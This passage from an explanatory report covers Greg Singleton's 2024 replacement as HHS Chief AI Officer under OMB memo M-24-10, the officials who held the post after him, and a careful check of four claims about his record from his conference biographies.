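
All four descriptions date from 2024 or earlier, and some of the powers may apply to AI differently in 2026. The department's priorities have changed since Singleton spoke. In June 2026, it held a public event on accelerating the adoption of AI in clinical care, where officials discussed using AI to improve care and reduce costs (HHS, 2026).

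## Replacement in 2024 and his account of his record

HHS replaced Singleton in May 2024, as a new White House rule on Chief AI Officers was taking effect. OMB had issued the rule on March 28 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), a memo that carried out part of Executive Order 14110. Every agency had 60 days to designate a Chief AI Officer, and at a large department like HHS the officer had to be an executive. In the civil service, that generally means a member of the Senior Executive Service, the managers who rank above the ordinary pay scale.

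OMB had a separate instruction for agencies that, like HHS, already had a Chief AI Officer. CDO Club's *Chief AI Officer Job Responsibilities at US Federal Agencies* reproduces the text, which required them to decide whether to "provide that individual with additional authority or appoint a new CAIO," and HHS appointed a new one.

### When and why HHS replaced him

The deadline was Monday, May 27. Alder reported two days later that Micky Tripathi, the head of ONC, was acting Chief AI Officer while HHS searched for a permanent one. HHS would not say when it had appointed him. An archived copy of the department's website still listed Singleton on May 14, and the page Alder saw when writing her story had last been reviewed on May 24. The change probably happened between those two dates, although government websites can be updated well after a decision is made.

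An HHS spokesperson told Alder that Singleton was still part of the department's IT workforce, and that OMB now required Chief AI Officers to be executives, to improve accountability. FedScoop's later article *HHS names three officials to lead AI, technology and data portfolios* reports that Singleton "moved out of the role after" the requirement. The rule is therefore the best explanation for the change, and it fits the timing well.

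But HHS did not say outright that Singleton's rank was too low, and his civil service grade is not public. The rule helps explain why HHS had to act, but less so why it chose someone else, since the memo allowed an agency to keep its officer and give him more authority. HHS may have chosen Tripathi partly because the job had changed. The department now had to plan for AI throughout health care, and Tripathi already co-chaired the task force doing that work. The spokesperson praised his "relationships across HHS and externally." Singleton's known career had been in government, while Tripathi, according to MeriTalk, had spent 15 years running the Massachusetts eHealth Collaborative and had also worked for private health technology companies.

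There is no evidence that HHS removed Singleton for poor performance. GAO's recommendations on the AI inventory were still open, but HHS did not mention them. The change of administration came eight months after his replacement, so it was not the cause.

HHS had warning of the rule from November 2023, when OMB published a draft, *AI in Government Memo Public Comment* (2023), that included the 60-day deadline and a section on how senior the officer should be. But HHS had no permanent successor ready. Giving the title to Tripathi was a quick way to comply, because OMB let agencies designate an existing executive. An OMB spokesperson told Axios, in *Federal agencies tap chief ai officers* (2024), that all 24 of the largest agencies and dozens of smaller ones had named an officer.

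### The post after Singleton

In July 2024, HHS reorganized its technology offices. It renamed ONC to ASTP/ONC to reflect a wider role in technology policy, and moved the department's top AI, data and technology posts there from the part of HHS that included the CIO's office. The Chief AI Officer would now work in a new Office of the Chief Technology Officer. HHS had not had a chief technology officer since 2020.

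Tripathi led the renamed office and remained acting Chief AI Officer. He told FedScoop, in *Staffing, AI policy top of mind for HHS’s new technology-focused assistant secretary*, that "job one" was to fill the three posts. His next priorities were complying with the OMB memo and setting AI policies, so that employees would use the technology and not "shy away from" it for fear of breaking a rule. His remarks suggest that the department's policies for its own staff were still unfinished when Singleton lost the post.

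The search took about seven months. Meghan Dierks became Chief AI Officer on December 30, 2024, according to FedScoop. She had been chief data officer at Komodo Health, a health care software company, and a professor at Harvard Medical School since 2001. She had also worked at the FDA's center for medical devices from 2006 to 2009. She had much more medical experience than Singleton, which suited a post that now covered the health industry as well as the department's own software.

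She took office three weeks before the change of administration. On April 30, 2025, Politico reported that HHS had appointed Peter Bowman-Davis to replace her. He was a senior advisor in Secretary Kennedy's office who had finished high school in 2021 and was on leave from Yale. Politico relied on internal documents and an anonymous official, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS taps AI chief*, and HHS declined to comment.

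By December 4, 2025, when HHS released its new AI strategy, its CIO, Clark Minor, was also acting Chief AI Officer. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* gives a preliminary assessment of the department's progress with AI, then sets out its plans, and quotes Kennedy as saying that HHS would be "the template for the utilization of AI." In its announcement, HHS called the strategy a first step, focused mainly on internal operations and efficiency, and said that work with private companies would come later. That focus made the strategy closer to the job Singleton took on in 2022 than to the task force's plan of January 2025.

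On March 31, 2026, HHS reversed the reorganization and moved the AI, data and technology chiefs back under the CIO, in Singleton's old office (HHS, 2026). Minor, the CIO, said that having them "under one roof" would help the department move faster on shared systems. ONC got its old name back and kept the lead in coordinating policy on AI in clinical care. The change separated the department's own use of AI from the oversight of AI in medicine, which had been brought together in Singleton's last months. FedScoop still described Minor as acting Chief AI Officer at that point, and an HHS staff list gives him both titles.

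Turnover in the CIO's office continued. In February 2026, six of its eight top officials held at least one of their jobs in an acting capacity, Nextgov/FCW reported in *HHS IT leadership experiences additional shakeup* (2026). By July 28, David Hong was acting CIO. HHS's *OCIO Leadership* (2026), the office's directory on that date, lists Arman Sharma as deputy, responsible for carrying out the AI strategy. It marks the chief technology officer's job as vacant but has no entry for a Chief AI Officer, so it is unclear whether anyone held the post then. No later appointment is known.

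### Singleton since May 2024

It is not known what Singleton did at HHS after he lost the post, or when he left. In 2025, BIO's first biography of him called him a former Chief AI Officer and listed no current employer. By June 2026 he was a founding partner of Octet Strategies. In BIO's 2026 biography, he writes that he advises clients "on how to lead their organizations into the AI era." He does not name the clients or describe the firm, and there is almost no other public information about it.

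BIO listed him as a speaker at its conventions in both years, but there seems to be no published account of what he said. His views on AI are therefore much better documented for 2023 and 2024 than for the period since.

The two BIO biographies also contain four large claims about his record. The 2026 version is in the first person, so he presumably wrote it, and the 2025 version contains the same claims in nearly the same words. AHIP's description of his job as Chief AI Officer, written while he held the post, includes none of them. This is only weak evidence against the claims, because AHIP's biography is short and he may have done some of the work after it appeared.

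### The ChatGPT deployment

Singleton credits himself with "pioneering the first secure federal ChatGPT deployment." He does not give the date, the number of users or the agency, though it was most likely HHS.

HHS's best-known deployment came in September 2025, when Minor was CIO and the department made ChatGPT available to employees across HHS. Singleton must mean something earlier, because his claim was already in the 2025 biography for the BIO convention, which is held in June. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the work he describes took place within the two and a half years or so between those dates. The most natural reading is that he means a pilot during his time as Chief AI Officer, but he stayed at HHS after May 2024 and could have worked on one then.

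Security was an obstacle for any department that wanted to try the technology. Employees who use the public version of ChatGPT send whatever they type to an outside company, which is unacceptable when it includes patients' details or confidential business information. A secure deployment would need to control where that information went and who could see it. Getting even a small pilot approved with those controls would have been a useful achievement.

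Whether it was the first depends on what every other federal agency was doing at the time, whether a trial with a few dozen users counts as a deployment, and whether a chatbot that an agency built on OpenAI's models counts as ChatGPT. Singleton may well have led an early pilot, but without a date or a description there is no way to compare it with the others.

### The 300 percent increase

He also says that as Chief AI Officer he led "transformative AI deployments, scaling adoption by 300%." Taken literally, that means adoption quadrupled, but he does not say what he counted or over what period.

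The department's AI inventory does not support the literal claim. Between the two lists from his tenure, the number of AI uses rose from 87 to 163, an increase of 87 percent. A 300 percent increase would have required 348 uses.

The 2024 list fits better if he used the percentage loosely. Its 271 entries are just over three times the 2022 total, and people often call a tripling a "300 percent" increase, though it is a 200 percent increase. But HHS published that list after replacing him, so he could claim only part of the growth. The inventory is also a poor measure of adoption, since many of its entries were not in operation.

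He may have counted something else, such as the number of employees with access to an AI tool. If a pilot grew from 100 users to 400, adoption of that tool would have risen by 300 percent, but that would be much less impressive than a fourfold increase across all of HHS.

### Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10

In the 2025 biography Singleton "co-authored national AI policies." A year later he named two of them, Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10.

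He very plausibly contributed to both. The White House normally asks departments to comment on draft orders that affect them, and this one gave HHS a lot to do. OMB also had good reason to want his advice, because he was one of the few officials in government who already held the job that M-24-10 would require at every agency.

Co-authorship is a stronger claim, and the documents can't confirm it. The president signs an executive order and OMB's director signs a memo, but neither document names the staff who drafted it. A reader can't tell whether an official wrote whole sections or sent in a page of comments. OMB also asked the public for comments on its draft of M-24-10, so many people outside government could say they had tried to shape it. The final memo opens almost word for word as OMB's draft did, which suggests its main framework was in place by November 2023. If Singleton was a co-author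 in the usual sense, he probably did much of his work before then.

In that case, he may have helped write the rule that HHS cited when it replaced him. He could have done so because he believed the job needed someone more senior, or because he expected HHS to promote him.

### The $250 million in investments

Finally, he claims he "spearheaded investments exceeding $250M to drive responsible AI adoption and ethical governance." This is about ten times what HHS paid for the Palantir software behind HHS Protect. He does not list the projects or say whether the money was his office's, the department's or someone else's. It is also unclear whether HHS had spent the money or only planned to, and over how many years.

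The Office of the Chief AI Officer probably didn't control that much money. Mek had wanted more funding for it when he left, and the department's agencies built or bought their own AI systems. More likely, Singleton counted those agencies' spending on projects he had promoted or helped to plan. If so, "spearheaded" might overstate his role in some of them.
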